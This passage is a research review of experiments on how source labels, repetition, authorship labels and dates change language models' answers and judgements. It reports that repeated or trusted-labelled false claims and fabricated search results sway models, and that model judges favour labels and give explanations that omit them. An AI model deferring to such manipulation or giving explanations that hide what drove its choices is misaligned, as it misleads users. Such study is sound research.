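Geng and colleagues also tested which part of the text changed the models' answers. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers on a selection of conservative works and questions, and still changed 90% after they blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. Perhaps the model responded to the book's general slant, much as it might infer a latent source from a document's style. But a long book can still contain plenty of relevant material without those 200 sentences. The study didn't vary any headers, so it tested the text against the opinions a model already had rather than against a header.

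### Crossing wrong headers with text length

The missing experiment would use texts from two sources, such as an encyclopedia and a forum. Researchers would show the model each text under its own header, under the other source's header and under no header, cutting the text off after 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. At each length, they would measure the log-probability the model assigns to the real next sentence. The difference between the results with the right and wrong headers would show how much influence the header still has.

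This difference should stay large at every length if the model follows the header, but vanish within a few tokens if it follows the content. Under the reliability view, it should vanish at longer lengths in models trained on more accurate headers. Testing this would require training several models, with perhaps 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the headers swapped between documents. The lengths at which the models stop following the header would also provide an estimate of α for real text.

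Some prompts should include a neutral passage, one that could come from either source, between the header and the conflicting text. If the header's influence declines during the neutral passage, distance is weakening it. If its influence declines only once the conflicting text begins, the conflicting text is weakening it.

A small version of this experiment wouldn't need any new training. Higuchi and colleagues' models already take five-token headers, and each string has one right header and 31 wrong ones. The researchers could change one token to create a mild conflict or all five to create a severe one, and test both at the prompt lengths they have already used.

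## Whether a source label settles which claim is believed

When two documents disagree and nothing else favours either claim, a language model usually reports the one with the more official source label. But this preference is weak, and repeating the other claim once is enough to reverse it. A trusted label can also make a model abandon a correct answer, though some models do this far more readily than others.

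### Equally plausible claims from invented sources

Ahdritz and Kleiman couldn't separate the effect of an address from that of style in the SMeL Test, but Schuster and colleagues could isolate the effect of the source label because they put every claim in a plain table. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. They moved numbers by up to 20% and exact dates by up to a year to keep both versions believable. Without source labels, the 13 models chose the altered version 48.7% to 53.6% of the time.

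The sources, also fictional, included newspapers such as the Arvenholm Examiner, government offices, social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and people with common American names. A prompt might contain a table from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights that gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 14 August 1987, and an otherwise identical table from a social media user that gives 15 October 1986. The model had to answer A or B.

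As a formula, the source preference for the label above claim A is

P(A | both labels) − P(A | no labels),

where P(A) is the model's probability for answer A divided by its combined probability for A and B. Suppose that without labels the model gives A a probability of 0.54 and B a probability of 0.36, with the rest on other tokens. P(A) is then 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. If P(A) rises to 0.72 when the labels appear, the source preference is 0.12. With the tables in the opposite order, the same model might go from 0.46 to 0.54, a preference of 0.08. The average is 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

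All 13 models preferred a claim with a source label to one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked governments first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven models ranked both governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual. No model's preferences were circular, and the models' rankings agreed fairly closely (0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

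The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompt. But the original instruction told the models that the data came "from sources", which may have drawn attention to the labels. When the researchers removed this hint, along with the note that marked a table as unsourced, institutional labels helped a claim less and individuals' names had mixed effects.

All the models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. The same numbers had no effect when the researchers presented them as article IDs, so the models weren't just following the bigger number. Academic titles, age and gender made only a small difference.

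The models' stated preferences contradicted their behaviour in about a fifth of comparisons, and these reversals tended to move outliers closer to the other models. Only Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured claims from young people over claims from old people, and both stated the opposite preference when asked about credibility. Agreement between models was 0.59 for the preferences they acted on and 0.77 for the ones they stated. Asking models for their opinions about sources would therefore make them seem more alike than their behaviour shows.

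Because the tables were neutral text, the results show that a label can decide which claim a model believes when the text favors neither. They don't show that a label can override the text below it. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning steps.

### Repeating the less credible claim

Schuster and colleagues then set one government office against social media users who outnumbered it or repeated a claim. The table shows the change in average source preference, in percentage points, from the baseline when each side supplied one table.

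| Social media side | Average change | Claim the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 | Government |
| Two tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

A second user who agreed with the first made little difference unless the table itself appeared again. A second copy of the table from the same user had almost as much effect as a copy from a new user, although it added no evidence. A careful reader would do roughly the opposite, and count the users who agree instead of the copies. The result may still fit the reliability view, which concerns how well a signal predicts text, because a string of words that has already appeared twice is quite likely to appear again.

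Labels still had some effect, since repetition swayed the models more when neither claim had a source. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition also helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

The researchers had more success when they retrained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They used a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the teacher's answers even when one of the tables appeared twice. The student's loss was

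0.2 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second teaches it to ignore repetition. The training used newspapers and named people as sources, while the test used government offices and social media users. The figures below are in percentage points.

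| Gemma-3-4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition, government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repetition, government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |

After retraining, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the comparison with no source and by 78.3% in the comparison with social media. The retrained model was also prompted to consider credibility, so retraining alone doesn't account for these drops. Having a source at all mattered much more than which source it was. This model originally preferred government over social media by only 3.4 points, which helps explain why a repeated table could reverse that preference so easily.

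Deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in this experiment. But real web pages rarely repeat a claim in identical form, and a developer wouldn't want to discard independent reports just because they agree.

A false claim can also gain influence when several documents make it, though one document sometimes has nearly the same effect. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) gave simulated agents ten search results and varied how many were fabricated. The agents accepted the fabricated claim 88.1% of the time when one result was fabricated, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were.

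### A trusted label on an answer the model knows is wrong

When a document's facts are invented, a model has little evidence besides the label for deciding whether to believe them. The case is harder when a polished encyclopedia entry says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, contradicting both its header and what the model learned in training.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested a one-sentence version of this conflict on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They selected multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, then repeated the questions with an added sentence endorsing a wrong option. The sentence attributed that option to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, a fact-checked encyclopedia entry, several independent sources or a lookup tool. To make the test harder, they used the wrong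 option that another model judged most plausible.

Every kind of source led the models to abandon some correct answers, and sources that sounded more credible did so more often. Experts and reference works changed far more answers than the user's opinion did. The lookup tool was particularly influential, and most models changed their answers nearly as often when the user merely reported what the tool had returned. When the user endorsed one wrong option and a more trustworthy source endorsed another, the models that changed their answer mostly followed the source.

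The user's opinion had about the same effect when the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers. This suggests that the models treat a stated answer as evidence, and use the label to judge how strong it is, rather than following the user's claims out of politeness.

If so, following a trusted label against one's own answer isn't always a mistake. Shapira and colleagues also told the models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as the figure rose. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer a probability of 95% and the suggested one 2%. If a source with accuracy p spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong options, its endorsement multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by

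9p/(1 − p).

The factor is 2.25 at 20% accuracy, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. The model's own answer starts ahead by 47.5 to 1, so only the 90% source should make it switch. But sources probably make tempting mistakes more often than absurd ones, and the researchers had picked a tempting option. If half of the source's errors fell on that option, the factor at 90% would be 18, which is below 47.5, and the model should keep its answer.

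The model mattered much more than the source label. Sonnet 5 adopted the suggested answer 98% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy and 78% of the time when it came from the user. For Opus 5, the figures were 27% and 21%. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so these averages don't show how often each model was misled. Opus 5 also rejected correct suggestions more often than Sonnet 5 did.

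Instructions that warned only against deferring to the user also made the models less responsive to experts and textbooks. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights that contributed to agreement with users, which also weakened the models' response to credible sources. When they selected weights again using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. The models apparently use partly the same mechanism to take in a stated answer, whoever states it.

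In these tests, the label and the claim appeared in a single sentence with no document around it. A trusted label might have less influence if the page below it were rambling or abusive.

### Real news outlets and false figures

Labels have much less effect when the model has to rely on its own knowledge of which sources are reliable. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After the model answered, they told it that a named news outlet gave a certain figure and asked for an updated answer. The figure was either correct or off by a factor of two or three in either direction. The outlets were 132 real news sites with published reliability ratings, and the researchers varied the outlet and the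 figure independently in about 670,000 trials.

When the question and the error were the same and only the outlet differed, the models changed their answer more for the more reliable outlet just 51% or 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. An outlet's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability did, but both effects were tiny. Their correlations with the size of the change were 0.07 and 0.03 respectively. Schuster and colleagues' models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation, so models may use popularity as a rough substitute for reliability.

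How wrong the figure was mattered more than which outlet it came from, at least for the better models. When a model's initial answer was right and the outlet's figure was false, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53%. Larger and newer models were generally better at resisting false figures and accepting helpful ones, but no better at distinguishing good outlets from bad. Across all trials, models that started with a wrong answer moved away from the truth about as often as towards it (22.1% of trials against 21.3%).

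The models rated outlets' reliability with some accuracy, but they misrated many outlets, and their answers only partly reflected their own ratings. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate an outlet before answering, the ratings correlated with the published ones at 0.41. How much the answers then changed correlated at 0.46 with the model's own rating of the outlet, but at only 0.09 with the published rating.

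The results were similar when the researchers told two models that a web search had verified the attribution. They checked this because a user who reports what a newspaper printed may have misread it, which would make the newspaper's name less relevant.

These findings seem to contradict those of Shapira and colleagues, but the labels were very different and the models were older. A phrase such as "a peer-reviewed reference" is an explicit claim of credibility, whereas the name of a news site carries little information for a model that hasn't learned about the site's record. A web address above a document is more like the name of a news site, so an ordinary header may influence a model's answer mainly when the site is famous or its type is obvious. Ashkinaze and colleagues also analyze the outlet and the error separately in their main results, so it remains unclear whether a respected name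 can make a wildly false figure believable.

### Relevance, style and statistics

None of these experiments tested the effect of writing style, because each claim appeared in a table or a single sentence. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had earlier used real web pages without labels. They collected passages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, then showed a model one passage from each side and recorded which side its answer agreed with. The prompts contained no addresses or dates and told the model to use only the text.

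A passage's relevance to the question mattered much more than a credible style. Adding scientific references or making the text sound more confident tended to have no effect or a slightly negative one. Models favored a passage substantially more often when it began with a line saying "The following text is about the question", followed by the question. This line names no source but appears where a header would, so a line in that position can make models more likely to favor a claim just by tying the document to the question.

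Wan and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but later studies suggest that credible-looking details can persuade models. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models read estimates from four sources, one of which disagreed with the rest. When that source described its methods and gave statistics, the models moved most of the way from the consensus to its estimate. A confidence interval too narrow for the data to support was as effective as a valid one. Vague talk of methodology without statistics had almost no influence.

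The six models in that study did criticise the statistics when they were given the claim alone and asked for a statistical review. However, they criticised every claim in that setting, so it isn't clear that they could tell the impossible statistics from the sound ones.

*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that an assertive tone had the largest effect when users gave models false medical information. This differs from Wan and colleagues' result for confident web pages, perhaps because models treat users' statements differently from retrieved passages.

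A direct comparison of label and style would need documents that vary the two separately. *DeepStress* (2026) comes close by testing search agents on documents that vary in trustworthiness, relevance and factual accuracy. But its definition of trustworthiness combines a page's address with its style and structure, so the test can't show which of these an agent relied on.

### Whether models mention the disagreement

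A user who sees only the final answer may not learn that the documents disagreed. Schuster and colleagues let models avoid choosing by adding the option "Can't be answered". Most models rarely used it, even when the tables had no labels and so nothing to settle the question. The three OLMo-2 models gave this option an average probability of 1.3% or less. Labels had no consistent effect on abstaining. Adding them lowered the probability of abstaining from 59.4% to 45.8% in Qwen2.5-32B, but raised it from 46.2% to 55.9% in Qwen2.5-14B.

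In longer answers, models can report a disagreement without refusing to answer. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often they do so by splitting each answer into claims and checking every claim against every document in the prompt. A claim counts as conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. An answer that acknowledges both sides gets a better score. For example, the statement that everyone should be vaccinated contradicts a document about severe allergies, but a statement that mentions an exception for people with such allergies does not.

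Three models answered 100 of Wan and colleagues' contentious questions. The share of conflicting claims was 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Asking for a balanced answer lowered these figures by less than two percentage points, and a stronger request raised Qwen's to 56%. On average, more documents supported the conflicting claims than opposed them, so the models weren't simply siding with the minority. They often stated the majority's position without mentioning that another document disagreed.

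In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) looked inside a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, for the cause of this failure to mention conflicts. They gave it two documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe any conflict before answering. It mentioned the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 cases, and in 22.4% it also declined to choose between the answers. In one case, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict.

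The researchers found a direction in the model's internal state that tracked which document the model was about to follow, regardless of the order of the documents. Pushing the state along this direction raised the share of answers that came from one of the documents from 51.5% to 74.7%, and pushing it the other way reduced the share to 32.2%. A different direction, in a later layer, tracked whether the model would mention the conflict. In 109 cases where the model had ignored the instruction to disclose the conflict, pushing the state towards disclosure and away from a one-sided answer made the model mention the conflict in 46.

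Choosing a source and reporting a disagreement therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this model. Assefa and Cho found a similar separation in Gemma 3 1B, but with less data, and much larger models may behave differently. Neither disclosure study varied the documents' source labels. A trusted label might make a model more likely to drop the other claim silently, or it might lead the model to mention both claims and explain its choice.

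## Whether a changed label changes the judgement of the same text

Language models often judge the same text differently when only its author or date label changes. The effect is large when a model has to choose between two texts of similar quality and the choice is a matter of taste. It was small or absent when models rated the logic of an argument, although the labels strongly affected people who rated the same arguments.

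### Queneau's exercises with the authors swapped

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story in ninety-nine styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, chose thirty of these in Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney version and one that avoids the letter "e". For each, they gave GPT-4 Queneau's plainest telling and a one-line instruction, and had it write another version in the same style. They asked 13 models and 556 people which of the two versions better matched the style.

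In one condition, judges saw no author labels, only "Version A" and "Version B". In the second, they saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". In the third, they saw these labels swapped. Each person took part in only one condition, so that nobody would notice the swap. For the models, each label was a line directly above the text, where a header would be.

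| Share of choices that went to the GPT-4 text | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| True labels | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 64.1% | 61.5% |
| Attribution bias (swapped minus true) | 34.3 points | 13.7 points |

The texts are the same with true and swapped labels, so the subtraction in the last row cancels out the judges' opinion of GPT-4's writing. A judge who ignored the labels would score 0, and one who always chose the text labelled as human would score 100.

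Among the models, the GPT-4 text lost 19.6 points with true labels and gained 14.7 with swapped labels, compared with no labels. Both labels changed at once, so it isn't clear how much of each change was a penalty for the AI label and how much was a reward for the human one.

All 13 models favoured the human label, and each did so more strongly than people did on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest bias and Llama 4 Maverick the smallest. Even excluding GPT-3.5 Turbo, the models' average bias was well above people's.

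The swapped labels contradicted the text, but only mildly. A reader who doesn't know the book would have little reason to doubt that Queneau could have written GPT-4's version.

### Reworded labels and fourteen AI authors

The original labels differed in more than authorship. One named Queneau, a celebrated writer, and his translator, and the other said "generated" instead of "written". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and again with "AI-authored" against "Human-authored". The bias was about as large as before in both tests, so Queneau's fame and the choice of verb can't explain it. It also remained when they removed the randomness from the models' answers.

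These checks all kept the contrast between human and AI, so they don't show whether a web address or a newspaper's name would have a similar effect on a judgement of style.

Another possible explanation was that labels had an unusually strong effect on how GPT-4's prose was judged. In a second study, 14 models (the original 13 and GPT-4) each wrote versions of all thirty exercises, and each model then judged all 420 texts against Queneau's. The judges chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels, a bias of 25.8 points. Leaving out any one model, as writer or as judge, gave a bias between 23.6 and 27.1 points, so the effect doesn't depend on one model's writing. But Queneau wrote the human text in every pair, so the study doesn't show how far the result depends on his texts.

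In the second study, the same model judged each pair of texts under both true and swapped labels, and it chose a different text in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons. Given the overall bias of 25.8 points, about 29% of the comparisons must have switched towards the human label and about 3% away from it. In the other two thirds, the same text won whichever label it had, so the text determined the choice more often than the label did, even though this experiment is among the best evidence that models follow the header.

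### Close pairs and a rule anyone can check

A simple model shows why the closeness of the texts matters. Suppose that a judge gives each text a score, and that the human label is worth b points more than the AI label. Let d be the score of the AI text minus the score of the human text, before labels. With true labels, the judge chooses the AI text only if d is greater than b. With swapped labels, it does so whenever d is greater than −b. The attribution bias is therefore the share of pairs for which

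−b < d < b.

A bias of 34.3 points could mean that the label has a large effect, or that it has a small effect and many of the pairs are close. Without labels, the models split almost evenly between Queneau and GPT-4, which suggests close pairs, but an even split can also result from clear preferences in both directions. In the science fiction exercise, the models chose GPT-4's version 78.9% of the time without labels, 46.2% with true labels and 84.6% with swapped labels.

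The experiment is strong evidence that a header can change a judgement, because the texts were identical and all 13 models' judgements shifted in the same direction. It is much weaker evidence that a header can override content. There is no correct answer to whether a Cockney monologue should use phonetic spelling or slang, so the content gave the judges little basis for a decision.

The exercise that bans the letter "e" is the exception, because anyone can check whether a text follows the rule. Wright's translation never breaks it, and GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 28.9% of runs with true labels and 63.9% of runs with swapped labels. Among people, the share fell from 38.7% to 18.2% when the labels were swapped, but each group had just over thirty people, so this drop could be due to chance.

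The content signal may have been weak here too, because the error that the label appeared to override may have been almost undetectable to a model, though a person could easily find it. Language models process text as tokens, not letters, and are known to be poor at tasks that depend on individual characters. GPT-4o Mini's output even praised the faulty text for leaving out the letter.

### Explanations that change with the label

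The models also gave a short reason for each choice, and the reasons changed with the labels. In the Cockney exercise, they chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39 when the labels were true and 35 times when they were swapped. With true labels, Claude 3.5 Haiku praised the human translation's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent". With the labels swapped, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same translation "nearly incomprehensible".

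Haverals and Martin used three language models to sort the arguments in the second study's explanations. When a judge discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, its argument switched to supporting the other text in 30.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% for arguments about clarity and 13.1% for arguments about originality. The researchers suggest that when a text is plainly unconventional or hard to read, the label affects the judge's description of it less.

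Each explanation came after the choice, so it may only justify a decision the model had already made, and a different decision would have required a different explanation.

The researchers propose two causes for the bias, neither of which the experiment tested. Training on human feedback may teach models to defer to people, and their training text may often mention AI writing alongside criticism. The second cause would fit the reliability view, since the label "AI-generated" would then predict a bad review well.

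### A model's own work and another model's

A label can also tell a model that it is judging its own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this with ten models released by spring 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Because a model might recognise its own writing style and prefer it for that reason, the models chose story ingredients instead of writing their own text. Each model selected 20 ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times.

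The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four scales, including originality and coherence. Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections. But when a model rated one of its own selections highly, the other models often did too. The preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each model's ratings, and left out two models that gave nearly everything the same scores.

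The test with labels paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had rated almost equally. Each selection was labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The judge rated one selection at a time.

| True source | Average rating labelled as the judge's own | Average rating labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
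| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the judgement by 0.43 points, while the true source had almost no effect. The researchers had matched the selections for quality, so the result doesn't show that a label outweighs a real difference in quality between sources.

Single ratings also show whether a label raises or lowers a score, which the paired choices in the Queneau experiment couldn't show. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under either label.

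Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect when models rated full research proposals from 1 to 10. Labelling a proposal as the model's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. They didn't test tasks with a correct answer, such as checking a proof, where the content could directly contradict the label.

### Attention to the label

The same paper cites *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the team that tested coding agents) as showing that model judges attend more closely to an authorship label than to the content. *Label Effects* did find more attention on the label, but only when attention is measured per token.

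Sun and colleagues used 150 health questions, each with an answer from a professional and one from GPT-4o, and put either "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated" on each answer. All eight models they tested gave the same answer a higher trust rating under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. In six open models, some of them different from the judges, they also measured attention just before the model gave its rating. They compared the two parts of the prompt with

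log[(attention to label ÷ tokens in label) / (attention to answer ÷ tokens in answer)].

The result was positive for every model, so the average label token got more attention than the average answer token. The answer can still get more attention in total, because it has far more tokens. If a 6-token label gets 3% of the attention and a 200-token answer gets 40%, each label token gets an average of 0.5% and each answer token 0.2%. The formula gives a positive result here, although the answer gets about thirteen times as much attention as the label.

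More attention to a label doesn't mean more trust in it. When the researchers replaced the author's name with the meaningless placeholder "[TAG]", the placeholder drew more attention than either real name. They say that attention is only a correlate and doesn't establish what caused a rating. Attention to "https://" was similarly misleading in the web-address experiments.

The content also affected the ratings. All eight models gave GPT-4o's answers higher trust ratings than the professionals' answers, whatever the label. The 40 people who rated some of the same material on a scale from 1 to 5 did the same.

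| Human ratings | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professional's answer | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o's answer | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People scored GPT-4o's answer under the less trusted label slightly higher than the professional's answer under the more trusted label. The answer's true source affected the score more than the label did, although the paper's text describes the effect of the true source as the smaller one.

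### A new date on an old passage

A date label can change a judgement in the same way. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They told the models that one text in each pair came from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the dates. Their prompt template gave the dates after the two texts, so they were labels but not strictly headers.

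| Texts | Judge | First text chosen when dated 2025 | First text chosen when dated 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | GPT-4o | 72% | 42% |
| Answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 42% |
| Stories | GPT-4o | 77% | 61% |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 73% |

Preferring the newer of two explanations can be sensible, since one from 1950 may be out of date. That would explain why the date affected answers more than stories, but not why GPT-4o would prefer a story because it is recent. The answers came from Reddit, so some probably mentioned things that didn't exist in 1950. The results don't show whether the date had less influence in those cases.

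The same researchers found that GPT-4o favoured a text attributed to an expert over one from an unknown source. Swapping these labels changed how often it chose the first answer by 18 percentage points, compared with 7 points when the label identified the author only as human. With 100 pairs per test, the smaller differences may be noise. Neither model mentioned a date or author label in its explanations, so a user who read only those would think that the models had judged the texts on clarity and completeness.

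Date labels matter most in practice when a model sorts search results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, put invented publication dates above passages from two standard search collections and had seven models rank them. All seven moved passages with recent dates up the list. The average date of the top ten became up to 4.78 years more recent, and individual passages moved by as many as 95 places. The effect was smaller in larger models.

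These are the largest shifts, and typical ones are smaller. Search results also tend to include many passages of similar relevance, so a small preference for recent dates could move a passage above many others. As with the paired texts, a small change in the model's judgement of the passage can be enough to change the outcome a lot.

### Bad arguments under a human label

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested how authorship labels affect ratings of comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, so they differed in quality in a way that doesn't depend on taste. One comment, for instance, argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each comment either had no label or was labelled as the work of a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. The researchers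 asked 505 people and three models to rate the comments' logic from 1 to 5.

The label strongly affected how people rated fallacious comments, but sound comments scored about the same under every label. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labelled as written by a human and 3.37 when labelled as written by a human with AI help. They averaged 2.53 under the AI label, 2.59 under the label for an AI with human help, and 2.40 with no label. Oddly, unlabelled fallacious comments scored much lower than those labelled as human, even though readers would normally assume that a person had written them.

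The models' ratings depended mainly on the argument.

| Model | Fallacious comments | Sound comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 3.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 | 3.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.19 | 2.85 |

The label had a small overall effect, but no two labels differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The label also didn't change how much the models marked down a fallacy. The results held when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the models to act as expert evaluators.

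Models were more easily swayed than people in the Queneau experiment, but less easily here. Rating one comment at a time may explain part of the difference, because a shift too small to show up on a five-point scale can still reverse a choice between two closely matched texts. But the models in the health study also rated one answer at a time, and the label still affected them.

The choice of models doesn't explain the difference either. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the judges that trusted health answers more under a human label, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the human label in the Queneau experiment. The most likely explanation is what the judges were asked. An author's identity has some bearing on whether a reader should trust medical advice, but not on whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

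The difference in quality was not extreme, since even experts often disagree about which of these comments contain a fallacy. The models still separated the two groups on average, and the labels had little effect on that. If an encyclopedia's address appeared above the angry Eiffel Tower post, a model might rate the post as more trustworthy without rating its reasoning any higher, but none of these experiments used a text that fitted its label so badly.
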